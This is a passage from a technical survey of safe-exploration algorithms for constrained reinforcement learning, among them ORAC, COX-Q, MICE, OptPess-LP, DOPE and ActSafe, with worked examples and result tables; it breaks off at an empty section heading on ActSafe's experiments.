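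The learned policies were also useful as guides for new agents with a real task. An agent guided by the unconstrained explorer reached high rewards quickly but was not clearly safer than one that learned from scratch. An agent with an overly cautious guide stayed safe but earned less than one with no guide. An agent guided by the policy trained with constrained entropy reached high rewards within the cost limit. This agent avoided much of the danger, but its guide had first had to learn where the hazards were.

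### Optimistic exploration with neural networks

Caution about cost can prevent an agent from finding a safe route. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in a maze with two paths. The short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long path always costs 4. A guard is present 15 percent of the time, so the short path costs 4.7 on average, which is within the limit of 5. But the risk-averse agents have to keep the average cost of the worst 5 percent of episodes below 5, and only the long path does that.

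An existing risk-averse algorithm, WCSAC, often took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues suspect that it overestimated the cost of the long path and so never explored it enough. Their algorithm, ORAC, uses a separate policy to collect data. It trains several networks to estimate reward and several to estimate cost, and treats disagreement between them as epistemic uncertainty. It then shifts each action to raise an optimistic estimate of reward and lower an optimistic estimate of worst-case cost. The weight on cost changes with the estimated cost. If λ is 2 and the cost limit is 5, an estimated cost of 4 lowers the weight to 1 and an estimated cost of 7 raises it to 4.

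The table gives the share of ten training runs that ended on the long path:

| Chance of a guard | Risk-neutral agent | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 30% | 80% |

The gains were smaller elsewhere. In a simulation of a building that must stay comfortable through power cuts, ORAC scored −1,299 and WCSAC −1,418. Both stayed within the cost limit, and their worst-case costs were almost the same. On a task with buttons and moving obstacles and a cost limit of 10, the average cost over the worst half of episodes was 9.6 for ORAC and 11.9 for WCSAC, but this difference was smaller than the spread between runs. At a stricter risk level, both exceeded the limit. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC is meant to produce a safe final policy and does not guarantee safe exploration.

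Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, try to control the cost of collecting data as well. Their algorithm, COX-Q, first checks the direction in which optimism would shift an action. Suppose an action consists of a speed and a turn towards the cabinet, more speed raises the expected reward, and both raise the expected cost equally. With λ = 0.2, the combined gradient is (0.8, −0.2), which increases speed more than it reduces the turn, so the expected cost would rise. If the estimated cost is already above the limit, COX-Q removes the part of the gradient that raises it, which leaves (0.5, −0.5). The robot still speeds up, but it turns away enough to offset the added cost.

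COX-Q then limits the size of the shift. If the estimated cost is 4, the cost limit is 5 and the full shift would add 2 to the cost, it makes only half the shift. It also reduces the maximum shift whenever the cost of recent episodes has been too high.

Li and colleagues tested COX-Q on four simulated robots with a speed limit, using ten runs per method. Its training costs stayed below the budget, most reliably in the middle and later parts of training, while other methods overshot on at least one robot. They also trained it to drive in simulated traffic, with a cost limit close to zero. For comparison they used CAL, which estimates cost conservatively and has no optimistic exploration, and a version of ORAC with the same value networks as COX-Q:

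| Scenario | Method | Collisions in 2,000 test drives | Test drives that ran out of time | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | CAL | 186 | 1 | 1,544 |
| | ORAC | 97 | 887 | 3,215 |
| | COX-Q | 99 | 0 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | CAL | 23 | 1 | 739 |
| | ORAC | 18 | 12 | 3,589 |
| | COX-Q | 12 | 0 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | CAL | 36 | 17 | 1,675 |
| | ORAC | 28 | 86 | 3,837 |
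| | COX-Q | 21 | 5 | 1,794 |

COX-Q cut unsafe training events by roughly half or more compared with ORAC, and its final policy was about as safe or safer. But CAL had fewer of these events than COX-Q in all three scenarios, so even constrained optimism added some danger while the agent learned. The driving results come from a single training run per method, and Li and colleagues had switched off the rule that reduces the maximum shift after costly episodes.

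On five navigation tasks, the exploration rule made little difference. Reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10 percent of the early steps. The agents still exceeded the limit early in training because their networks underestimated the cost. Li and colleagues conclude that when costly events are rare, the main obstacle is this underestimation rather than the exploration method.

### When the agent underestimates cost

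Even random errors in the estimates lead to underestimation, because the agent looks for actions with low estimated cost. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 5, and each estimate is too high or too low by 1 with equal probability. The lower estimate is 4 in three cases out of four and 6 in the fourth, so it averages 4.5. With ten actions, the lowest estimate averages almost exactly 4. The agent then uses these low values to estimate the cost of earlier states, and the error spreads.

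Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared the cost estimates of two standard algorithms, one using a trust region and one using a multiplier, with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. Both consistently underestimated the cost. An exploration bonus makes this worse because it draws the agent to states where the estimates are based on little data.

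Their method, MICE, corrects the estimates with a pseudo-count of danger. The agent remembers the states in which it recently incurred a cost, in compressed form. For each new state it finds the ten nearest remembered states and computes an intrinsic cost

cᴵ = √(Σ 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001)).

A remembered state at distance 0 adds 1 to the sum, and one at distance 0.1 adds 0.09. If four of the ten match the current state exactly and the rest are far away, the intrinsic cost is about 2. If the four are at distance 0.1 instead, it is about 0.6. Unlike an ordinary exploration bonus, which shrinks with the number of visits, this cost grows with the number of harmful visits. The agent adds it to the real cost with a weight that falls when its cost estimates are too high and rises when they are too low. The weight also fades over time so that the estimates can converge to the true cost.

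Gao and colleagues trained agents on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, for ten million steps, with six runs per method. MICE reduced violations considerably and earned about as much reward as the other methods, or more. On the running tasks, its average cost never exceeded the limit of 25. Replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3, so caution alone does not explain the improvement.

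MICE has no novelty bonus, but designers could add one to the reward and keep the intrinsic cost in the constraint. The two would not cancel out, because the memory contains only places where something has already gone wrong. An unvisited place would earn the full bonus and incur almost no intrinsic cost unless it resembled a remembered danger. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data for uses such as driving, where collecting unsafe experience is too expensive.

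### No promise for any single episode

None of these methods guarantees that the agent stays within the budget in every training episode. Gao and colleagues come closest, proving that after a single trust-region update, the new policy's expected cost is at most the budget d, minus the expected total of weighted intrinsic cost, plus an error term. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a trust region of size 0.01, the error term is about 1,400 times the largest expected change in future cost that the update causes in any one state. A change of 0.1 would add 140 to the bound, which leaves little protection when the budget is 25. The bound also assumes that the agent knows the relevant costs, although it has to estimate them.

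Müller and colleagues point out that no algorithm can explore an unknown CMDP without violations unless it makes further assumptions. Two rooms may look identical to the robot in everything it has tried so far, even though an untried route is harmless in one and leads into the cabinet in the other. The robot cannot tell which room it is in without trying the route, and a bonus only makes it try sooner. At the start every route is untried, so even the first episode may exceed the budget. To avoid that, the robot needs to know at least one safe policy before it begins.

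## Choosing only among policies already shown to be safe

Suppose we know from the start that the robot never hits the glass cabinet on the long route. The long route is then a baseline policy π₀ with an expected cost d₀ of 0. The safety budget d is 0.05, and the robot can use the slack, d − d₀, for exploration. If a trip can cause at most one collision, the robot may take the short route in 5 percent of episodes before it has any data on that route. Even if every one of those trips ended in a collision, the expected cost would be 0.05, which is within the budget.

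With experience the robot can take the short route more often. After n trips it adds the 95 percent margin, √(ln 20 / 2n), to the measured collision rate, whereas OptCMDP-bonus subtracts its margin. It then takes the short route as often as this pessimistic cost allows. If the measured rate is 0.2 throughout, the numbers develop as follows:

| Trips so far | Pessimistic cost of the short route | Share of episodes on it | True expected cost | Expected reward |
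|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0.010 | 6.20 |
| 10 | 0.587 | 9% | 0.017 | 6.34 |
| 100 | 0.322 | 16% | 0.031 | 6.62 |
| 400 | 0.261 | 19% | 0.038 | 6.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.212 | 24% | 0.047 | 6.94 |

The true expected cost is within the budget in every row, but the robot learns slowly. Its first 100 trips take about 860 episodes on average, and even after 10,000 trips it earns slightly less than the 7 points that the best permitted policy earns.

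The certified safe set contains the policies that meet the budget under pessimistic cost estimates. The algorithms in this section choose among them using the same kind of optimistic reward estimates as UCBVI. They use the same count-based uncertainty twice, adding it to the estimated reward as a bonus and to the estimated cost as a penalty. The bonus encourages the agent to try actions it has rarely taken, but the penalty raises their estimated cost, so the agent can take them only as often as the budget allows.

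### OptPess-LP step by step

Liu and colleagues used this rule in 2021 to guarantee safety in every training episode. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, is named for "optimistic pessimism" and "linear programme".

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) uses a small test problem with three states, numbered 1 to 3, arranged in a circle. An episode has six steps, and at each step the agent either moves to the next state or stays. Moving has no reward or cost. Staying gives a reward equal to the state's number and has a cost of 1, and the cost budget d is 3. (The paper describes the state number as a quantity to minimise, but then always moving would be optimal and the budget would not matter, so it is treated here as a reward.) With the rewards divided by 3, so that no step earns more than 1, the best permitted policy goes to state 3 and stays there for three steps, earning 3 points.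 The baseline stays 0.6 times per episode on average and earns 0.6 points.

Before each episode, OptPess-LP goes through these steps:

1. It computes the average reward r̂, the average cost ĉ and the observed transition frequencies P̂ for every state, action and step of the episode. It also computes the uncertainty β = √(Z/n), where n is the visit count (or 1 if there have been no visits) and Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ).
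2. It replaces the reward by r̂ + αβ, where α is the bonus multiplier, and the cost by ĉ + (1 + SH)β.
3. It calculates the baseline's expected cost under these pessimistic estimates. If the result is (d + d₀)/2 or more, the agent runs the baseline for this episode.
4. Otherwise, it solves a linear programme to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among all policies with a pessimistic cost of at most d. The variables are the probabilities of taking each action in each state at each step, 36 of them in the circle.

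The factor 1 + SH in the penalty covers two kinds of error. The average cost may be wrong by up to β, which accounts for the 1. Each of the S transition probabilities may also be wrong by up to β, and arriving in a different state can change the later cost by up to H, which accounts for the SH. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the estimates are within their margins throughout training, so a policy's pessimistic cost is never below its true cost and every policy in the certified set is safe.

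The third step is necessary because at first no policy passes the test, not even the baseline. The designers know that the baseline is safe, but the algorithm's estimates are still too uncertain to confirm it. The agent therefore runs the baseline until the baseline's pessimistic cost has fallen to halfway between d and d₀, which leaves half of the slack for exploration.

In the circle, with a million episodes and δ = 0.05, Z is 24.27 and the penalty is 19β. Suppose for simplicity that the baseline visits the same state-action pairs in every episode and that the measured cost is exactly 0.6. After n episodes, the baseline passes when

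0.6 + 6 × 19 × √(24.27/n) < 1.8.

This requires √(n/24.27) to exceed 95, so n must be about 219,000. A baseline that varies its actions takes longer because it spreads its visits over more pairs. The circle's baseline has to vary its actions because any fixed sequence of moves and stays has a whole-number cost. During those 219,000 episodes, the agent earns 2.4 points less per episode than the best permitted policy, or about 526,000 points less in total.

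Exploration is also slow after this phase ends. The penalty for an untried action is 19 × √24.27, or about 94, even though no step can cost more than 1. The baseline uses 1.8 of the budget of 3, leaving 1.2, so the agent can try the new action in only about 1.3 percent of episodes. After 100 visits the penalty falls to 9.4, and the agent can take the action in about 13 percent of episodes if nothing else adds to the cost.

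### Why the bonus depends on the slack

A bonus of 19β would be enough for optimism in the circle if there were no constraint. Liu and colleagues use 209β with the constraint because pessimism can make a good policy look worse than a poor one whose cost is better known.

Suppose the robot's room has a second short route, which also earns 10 points but leads to a collision in one crossing out of four. The robot knows this rate almost exactly, so it is allowed to take the second route in 20 percent of episodes, which earns 6.8 points on average. After 100 trips on the first route, whose true collision rate is one in five, it is allowed to take that route in only 15.5 percent of episodes, which earns 6.62 points on average. Without a bonus, it keeps using the second route and never learns that the first would eventually allow 7 points. A bonus of 1.2 points per trip on the first route is enough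 to make it switch.

The general proof needs a bonus large enough for every such case. Let W be the largest amount by which the pessimistic cost of the best permitted policy π* can exceed its true cost. The true cost is at most d, so the pessimistic cost is at most d + W, and π* may fail the test. However, a mixture that follows π* with probability γ and the baseline otherwise can still pass. Once the baseline's pessimistic cost is below (d + d₀)/2, the mixture passes if

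γ(d + W) + (1 − γ)(d + d₀)/2 ≤ d.

The largest γ that satisfies this is

γ = (d − d₀) / (d − d₀ + 2W).

In the circle, γ is 0.6 with a slack of 2.4 and W = 0.8, but γ would be 0.13 if the slack were 0.24.

The algorithm never computes this mixture, but the linear programme considers it along with every other certified policy. The policy it selects therefore has an optimistic reward at least as high as the mixture's. Let R̄(π*) be the reward of π* with all bonuses included. Even if the baseline earns nothing, the mixture's optimistic reward is γR̄(π*). The regret proof for UCBVI carries over if this is at least R(π*), which is the same as

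R̄(π*) − R(π*) ≥ 2W · R(π*) / (d − d₀).

With W = 0.8, the bonuses have to add 2 points to the 3 that π* really earns, because 0.6 × 5 = 3. The algorithm does not know R(π*), so Liu and colleagues use H, the highest total that any policy could earn. W is at most 2(1 + SH) times the expected sum of β over the episode. Adding the bonus required for ordinary optimism gives

α = (1 + SH) + 4H(1 + SH)/(d − d₀).

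For the circle, this is 19 + 456/2.4 = 209. An untried action then has a bonus of about 1,030 points, although the agent can earn at most 6 points in an episode. The bonus is 11 times the cost penalty for every action, no matter how often the agent has tried it.

The next table gives the multiplier and the length of the baseline phase for other baselines in the circle, again assuming that the baseline repeats the same state-action pairs:

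| Baseline's cost d₀ | Slack | Bonus multiplier | Episodes on the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 171 | 140,000 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 188 | 173,000 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 209 | 219,000 |
| 1.8 | 1.2 | 399 | 876,000 |
| 2.7 | 0.3 | 1,539 | all 1,000,000 |

A baseline whose cost is far below the budget is therefore useful even if it earns little reward. If its cost is close to the budget, the algorithm may never try another policy.

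It is unclear how much of this dependence on the slack is unavoidable. In the room with one short route, the bonus only has to be 20 times the margin on the collision rate, whether the budget is 0.05 or 0.005. A smaller slack leaves less room for exploration, but it also reduces the best permitted policy's possible gain in reward over the baseline. The general proof replaces this gain with H, which does not shrink with the slack. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the regret bounds of all the comparable safe algorithms it lists contain √K divided by the slack, and that whether this division is necessary is an open question. In a lower bound for slot machines, the slack appears only in a separate term, 1/(d − d₀)², that does not grow with K.

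### Optimism about the transitions

Liu and colleagues published no experiments, but when Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, it ran the baseline for very long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE ("doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration"), also has a reward bonus and a cost penalty, but it adds optimism about the transition probabilities. Before each episode, it chooses a policy together with transition probabilities consistent with the data, maximising reward plus bonus while keeping cost plus penalty within the budget.

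Suppose the data don't show whether an action leads to a well-explored state or to one the agent has never visited. DOPE may plan as if the action leads to the well-explored state, because penalties are small there. More policies then pass the test than would pass with the average transition frequencies.

This assumption might also make a dangerous policy look safe. DOPE prevents that with its penalty, which raises the cost of an action to

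ĉ + β_c + H · β_P,

where β_c is the margin for the average cost and β_P is the sum of the margins for all the transition probabilities. The last term covers the largest amount by which the true expected cost can exceed the cost under the favourable transitions. A policy that meets the budget in DOPE's plan therefore also meets it in reality, with high probability. The reward bonus is

(3H · β_c + H² · β_P) / (d − d₀),

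which again grows as the slack shrinks. In the circle it is 7.5 times the penalty for the cost estimate and 2.5 times the penalty for the transitions, compared with 11 times in OptPess-LP. The linear programme is larger, with 108 variables instead of 36, because it has to choose the transitions too.

Bura and colleagues compared four algorithms, OptCMDP, AlwaysSafe, OptPess-LP and DOPE, averaging results over 20 runs. OptCMDP is optimistic about cost and does not try to stay safe while it learns. AlwaysSafe, an earlier method, tightens the constraint by a rule of thumb and works only if designers can separate the parts of the environment that matter for safety from the rest.

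In the first experiment, the circle, DOPE's regret switched from linear growth to √K growth sooner than that of the other two safe methods, and its total regret was low. OptPess-LP kept using the baseline policy for a long time and had high regret. Neither version of AlwaysSafe reached √K growth. None of the safe methods ever exceeded the budget, while OptCMDP's violations added up to a large total.

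In the second experiment, a wireless base station sent video to a device that could store up to 20 packets. At each of ten steps, the agent chose a fast service, which delivered a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, which delivered it with probability 0.1. The aim was to keep the device from running out of packets while using the fast service no more than five times per episode on average. DOPE's regret grew linearly while it ran the baseline, then slowed to √K growth. OptPess-LP's regret was still growing linearly when the experiment ended. OptCMDP had the lowest regret but broke the usage limit many times. A third experiment, in which a shop ordered stock for a week, gave the same ranking.

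DOPE differs from OptPess-LP in a second way that may explain much of its advantage. Its margin for a transition probability is

√(4p̂(1 − p̂)L/n) + 14L/(3n), with L = ln(2SAHK/δ),

where p̂ is the observed frequency. If an action always leads to the same state, p̂ is 0 or 1, the first term vanishes and the margin shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Every action in the circle is of this kind. For a baseline that repeats the same pairs, the condition that Bura and colleagues derive for ending the baseline phase holds after about 7,300 episodes, compared with 219,000 for OptPess-LP. They credit DOPE's results to its double optimism, but the experiments do not separate it from the narrower margins.

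They also varied the baseline, and less cautious baselines led to modestly lower regret. This is consistent with the table above because a less cautious baseline also collects more reward in each episode while the agent is waiting.

The theoretical difference between the two algorithms is small. DOPE's regret bound is lower by a factor of √S, which is 1.7 in the circle and 4.6 for the 21 possible states of the video store. Kitamura and colleagues also list a newer bound by Yu and colleagues that grows more slowly with the length of the episode. The next table gives the main part of each bound for a million episodes of the circle, without constants and logarithms:

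| Algorithm | Main part of the regret bound | Value in the circle |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H³√(S³AK) / (d − d₀) | 661,000 |
| DOPE | H³√(S²AK) / (d − d₀) | 382,000 |
| Yu and colleagues | √(S²AH⁵K) / (d − d₀) | 156,000 |

For comparison, an agent that never left the baseline would lose 2.4 million points. The proof for DOPE also contains a term of order S⁴H⁹A/(d − d₀)² that does not grow with K. In the circle this term is about 283 million, so the √K term becomes larger only after more than 500 billion episodes. The experiments are therefore better evidence for DOPE than its bound is.

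Bura and colleagues warn that DOPE limits only the expected cost, so a system may still enter harmful states in a small share of episodes. In a power grid, even one such event could trip the circuit breakers.

### When there are too many states to count

Kitamura and colleagues extended safe exploration in every episode to environments too large to solve with a linear programme, provided that the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features of each state and action. In this setting, the elliptical bonus replaces β.

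A slot-machine problem illustrates the rule for using the baseline. The agent runs the baseline only while its uncertainty about the baseline's cost is more than half the slack. Each run reduces this uncertainty, so the number of baseline runs grows only with the logarithm of K. Earlier methods for slot machines relied on a safe action that designers could write as a list of numbers. Such a list does not work for a policy that chooses different actions in different states.

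For the full problem, Kitamura and colleagues replace the linear programme with a search for a single number, λ. Their algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, scores each action by its optimistic reward minus λ times its pessimistic cost, plus a bonus that depends on the slack. It picks actions at random, giving higher probabilities to those with higher scores. A larger λ generally leads to a safer policy. The algorithm repeatedly halves an interval to find a λ close to the smallest one that passes the pessimistic test. For example, if 8 passes and 4 fails, it tries 6 next. If even the largest permitted λ fails, the agent runs the baseline.

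OPSE-LCMDP was the first algorithm to combine safety in every episode, √K regret and manageable computation for this class of problems. The best earlier method violated the constraint during learning and needed on the order of Kᴴ operations, which is 10³⁶ for a million episodes of six steps. Other methods for such problems apply a safety limit to every step, which can be too strict. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone that can tolerate a short burst of high energy use but not an empty battery.

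With D features, the main part of the regret bound is √(D⁵H⁸K)/(d − d₀). If the circle has one feature for each of its six state-action pairs, this comes to 48 million, about 300 times the bound of Yu and colleagues and far more than the agent could lose. The bound is useful only for much longer training, and the method is useful only when there are too many states for a table. The guarantee, like the elliptical bonus, depends on having the right features. If the features leave out a source of danger, the pessimistic cost can be too low.

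### Mixing with the baseline in every episode

Liu and colleagues mix π* with the baseline only in their proof. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, mix policies in the algorithm itself. Their agent first chooses a candidate policy using optimistic estimates of both reward and cost, so the candidate may be unsafe. It then calculates the candidate's pessimistic cost C̄. If C̄ is above d, the agent runs the baseline for the whole episode with probability

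ψ = (C̄ − d) / (C̄ − d₀)

and the candidate otherwise. The expected cost is then at most ψd₀ + (1 − ψ)C̄ = d.

This rule produces the first table of this section. With no data, C̄ is 1, so ψ is 0.95 and the robot takes the short route in 5 percent of episodes. In the circle, C̄ never exceeds 6 because Li and colleagues cap it at the highest possible cost, which OptPess-LP does not do. ψ therefore starts at (6 − 3)/(6 − 0.6) = 0.56, and the agent can try a new policy in 44 percent of episodes from the start instead of waiting for 219,000 episodes.

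The guarantee applies to the whole policy, including the random choice. In an episode where the candidate is chosen, the expected cost may be as high as 6, twice the budget. This is acceptable if designers care about the average number of minor collisions, but not if they want to certify every route the robot takes.

Li and colleagues developed the method for problems with several rewards, such as speed and energy saving, and one or more cost limits. The best policy depends on how much weight the user gives each reward. For each reward, they measure how far a policy falls short of the highest value that any safe policy can achieve, and multiply this shortfall by the weight. They then minimise a smoothed version of the largest weighted shortfall. Suppose the highest safe values are 10 and 8 and the weights are equal. A policy that earns 9 and 5 has shortfalls of 1 and 3, and one that earns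 8 and 6 has shortfalls of 2 and 2. Both earn 14 in total, but the second is better by this standard because its largest shortfall is smaller.

The agent does not know the highest safe values in advance, so it learns a separate policy for each reward alongside the main one. All of these policies have to be safe while it learns. With m rewards, each round takes m + 1 episodes. Li and colleagues prove that after T rounds the final policy falls short of the best one by at most order 1/√T, and that every policy the agent ran was safe with high probability. The bound contains the factor (H/(d − d₀))², so it is more sensitive to the slack than the bound for OptPess-LP. The factor is 6.25 in the circle and would be 400 with a slack of 0.3.

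A second version of the algorithm explores before anyone has chosen the weights. The agent receives no task reward, only a bonus for uncertainty about rewards or transitions, and uses the same rule for mixing in the baseline. It can later use the data to compute a safe policy for any weights without exploring further. Every policy it runs meets the budget, unlike those of Yang and Spaan's agent, which also explored without a task reward. However, the method works only in environments small enough for counts.

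### Starting without a known safe policy

Designers may have a policy that they believe to be safe without knowing its expected cost. Li and colleagues let the agent run it until the measured total cost is clearly below the budget. With one constraint, this takes at most

1 + 8H² ln(4T/δ) / (d − d₀)²

episodes with high probability, or about 910 in the circle for T = 1,000,000. This is much faster than the baseline phase of OptPess-LP because the agent only averages the total cost of whole episodes. It does not need accurate estimates for every state, action and transition along the way.

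Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for designers who don't know a safe policy. They only need to know that some policy has an expected cost of d₀. The algorithm uses a multiplier and estimates both reward and cost optimistically. To compensate, it replaces the budget d in episode k with d − εₖ, where εₖ shrinks roughly as 1/√k. Early episodes may exceed the true budget, but the tighter limit later leaves enough of the budget unused to offset them. Total constraint violation, with safe episodes counted against unsafe ones, then stays below a constant however long training lasts, while regret still grows as √K.

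The constant can be very large. In the circle, εₖ is still 6.8 after a million episodes, so the tightened budget is negative and no policy can meet it. The proof requires εₖ to fall to 1.2, half the slack, which takes about 36 million episodes. The bound on total violation includes this number of episodes multiplied by H − d = 3, so it exceeds 100 million.

Li and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for this case by confining all violations to an initial phase. During this phase, one learning algorithm searches for policies with low cost while a second shifts weight towards the constraints that those policies come closest to breaking or break by the most. The phase ends once the total unused budget is too large to be due to chance. The agent then takes a random mixture of the policies it has run as its baseline. Every policy it runs after that is safe with high probability, and the total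 violation of the main policies is at most the length of the initial phase multiplied by the highest possible cost of an episode. Safe episodes do not offset unsafe ones in this total. Designers could run the initial phase under supervision, or in a place where a collision does little harm, and then move the robot to the room with the glass cabinet, provided the two environments behave the same way.

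## Exploring in order to enlarge the safe set

OptPess-LP and DOPE optimize for reward, and their certified safe set grows as a by-product. They use bonuses far larger than any reward the agent could earn to make the set grow where needed. Other methods make expansion a goal in itself, gathering data in order to certify more policies as safe.

### How an agent gets stuck

Suppose the room has a row of parallel routes to the dock. The designers want to certify every route before the robot first takes it, so the robot may not try an unknown route even in 5 percent of episodes. They know the collision rates of neighbouring routes differ by at most 0.03. The budget d is again 0.05, and route 1 is the baseline.

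| Route | Reward | True collision rate | Highest rate possible, given route 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The robot may take route 2 immediately. Route 3 is safe and earns the most, but the robot may not take it yet because its collision rate could be as high as 0.06. To certify route 3, the robot has to show that the rate on route 2 is at most 0.02, since 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. At 95 percent confidence, this takes 149 trips without a collision. Each trip earns 1 point less than route 1, so the robot gives up 149 points to collect the evidence. Route 3 then earns 2 points more per episode than route 1, which makes up the loss in 75 episodes.

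A bonus for uncertainty about reward doesn't produce these trips. With a bonus of 3/√n, the robot takes route 2 at most nine times, because after that the bonus is no larger than the one point it loses by not taking route 1. By then it has correctly learned that route 2 earns less, so it has no reason to go back, even though only route 2 can provide the data needed to certify route 3.

### SafeOpt and its descendants

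Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, studied this problem for tasks with one decision per round, such as choosing the settings of a medical device. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, uses a Gaussian process to compute a confidence interval for each decision. Let C̄(x) be the upper confidence limit on the cost of decision x, and L the fastest rate at which cost can change from one decision to another. SafeOpt certifies a new decision x′ if some certified decision x satisfies

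C̄(x) + L · distance(x, x′) ≤ d.

In the example, L is 0.03 per route. SafeOpt then looks for two kinds of certified decision. *Expanders* are those whose measurements could, if favourable, certify new decisions, and *maximisers* are those that could still be the best in the certified set. In each round, SafeOpt picks the expander or maximiser whose value is most uncertain. Route 2 is an expander, so it remains a candidate even when it can no longer be the best route.

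Sui and colleagues place the safety limit on the reward itself, which has to stay above a threshold. Decisions at the edge of the safe region therefore tend to have the lowest permitted rewards, and an agent seeking high rewards avoids them. They compared SafeOpt with an algorithm that picks the certified decision with the highest optimistic reward estimate. On 100 random functions, with 100 starting points each, SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable value on average, because the other algorithm sometimes got stuck. The two performed about equally well on film ratings and on the muscle responses of rats to spinal cord stimulation, so the problem doesn't arise in every task.

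The guarantee depends on L. If the designers assumed an L of 0.06 per route instead of 0.03, the robot could not certify even route 2. If they assumed 0.01, it would certify every route up to five places away, including any that are dangerous.

Later work changed how the agent divides its effort between expanding the safe set and searching it for the best decision. The algorithm in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) expands the set first and searches it afterwards. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes how this search can stop the expansion before the set contains the true safe optimum. Expansion alone is inefficient, because the agent keeps measuring the border long after the set has stopped growing.

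Safe exploration is harder for a moving robot, because it cannot jump directly to any state to measure it. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause let the agent enter a state only if the state is safe and the agent can safely get there and back. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, requires the agent to know where each action leads. They tested it with a simulated rover on a map of 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain, where climbing too steep a slope could damage the rover. In 525 iterations the rover explored over 80 percent of the area it could safely reach.

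Three variants show which parts of the method mattered. A rover that did not check whether it could get back soon got stuck, and one that had no safety limit crossed the rim of a crater. A rover that visited the most uncertain safe places, whether or not they could expand the safe set, stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area. Turchetta and colleagues used narrower confidence intervals than their theorem requires, so the theorem does not cover these runs.

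*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends this approach to environments where actions have random results. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Each new measurement then takes the same small amount of computation, regardless of how many the agent has already collected. Their agent found nearly three times as many safe states as a method based on Gaussian processes, in a fraction of the time and without violating a safety constraint. However, for a given neighbourhood size, part of the average's error margin never shrinks, no matter how much data the agent collects.

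### ActSafe

These methods certify individual states or decisions, whereas ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) certifies whole policies in environments with continuous states and actions. The agent learns a model that gives, for each state s and action a, a mean prediction μₙ(s,a) of the next state and an epistemic uncertainty σₙ(s,a), where n is the episode number. The model is a Gaussian process in the theory and an ensemble of neural networks in the larger experiments.

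The *plausible models* are all the rules f that stay within a fixed multiple of σₙ(s,a) of the mean prediction, for every state and action and after every episode so far. With high probability the true rules are among them. Let C(π, f) be the expected cost of policy π if the environment follows f. The worst-case cost is

C̄ₙ(π) = max over plausible f of C(π, f).

ActSafe starts with at least one policy known to be safe. It adds a policy π to the certified set if some certified policy π′ satisfies

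C̄ₙ(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

This is SafeOpt's rule with policies in place of decisions. D(π, π′) limits how much more π can cost than π′. It is the expected sum, over the H steps of an episode that follows π′, of

min(L_c · Δa, 2c_max) + H · c_max · min(L_f · Δa / σ, 1).

Here Δa is the difference between the two policies' actions in the current state, and c_max is the highest possible cost of a step. L_c and L_f limit how fast the cost and the next state can change with the action, and σ is the strength of the environment's random noise. The first term covers the immediate change in cost. The second covers the change in cost over the rest of the episode if the different action leads to a different state.

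D is very conservative. Suppose an action is a speed in metres per second, an episode has ten steps, L_c, L_f and c_max are all 1, and σ is 0.1. If two policies differ by 0.01 metres per second at every step, D is 10 × (0.01 + 10 × 0.1) = 10.1, which is more than the highest possible cost of an episode. If 0.05 units of the cost budget remain, the rule adds only policies that differ by less than about 0.00005 metres per second.

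To expand the set, the agent has to lower the worst-case cost of the policies it already has. If a certified policy has a true cost of 0.01 but a worst-case cost of 0.05, it uses up the whole budget and certifies nothing new. Once data have brought the worst-case cost down to 0.02, it leaves 0.03 for D. In its first stage, ActSafe therefore ignores the task reward and solves

maximise the expected sum of ‖σₙ₋₁(s,a)‖ over certified π and plausible f.

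In its first stage, ActSafe uses model uncertainty as the only reward. Like DOPE, it plans with the most favourable model that the data allow, which here is the one under which the agent would reach the most uncertain states. After a set number of episodes, it switches to the second stage and maximises task reward within the certified set.

Unlike SafeOpt, ActSafe rewards uncertainty anywhere in the certified set, including places where more data would not expand the set. Turchetta and colleagues' rover explored slowly when it targeted uncertainty in this way. However, it is much harder to work out which measurements would expand the set for policies.

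With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that ActSafe runs has an expected cost of at most d. After enough episodes, its final policy also earns a reward within ε of the best policy that could be certified as safe in a fixed number of expansions if the agent knew all costs to within ε. The number of episodes in the theorem grows at least as fast as H⁶/ε², where H is the number of steps per episode. The factor H⁶ is one million for ten-step episodes and 10¹⁸ for the 1,000-step episodes common in robot simulations, so the theorem shows that learning ends but doesn't usefully predict how long it takes.

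### What happened in ActSafe's experiments

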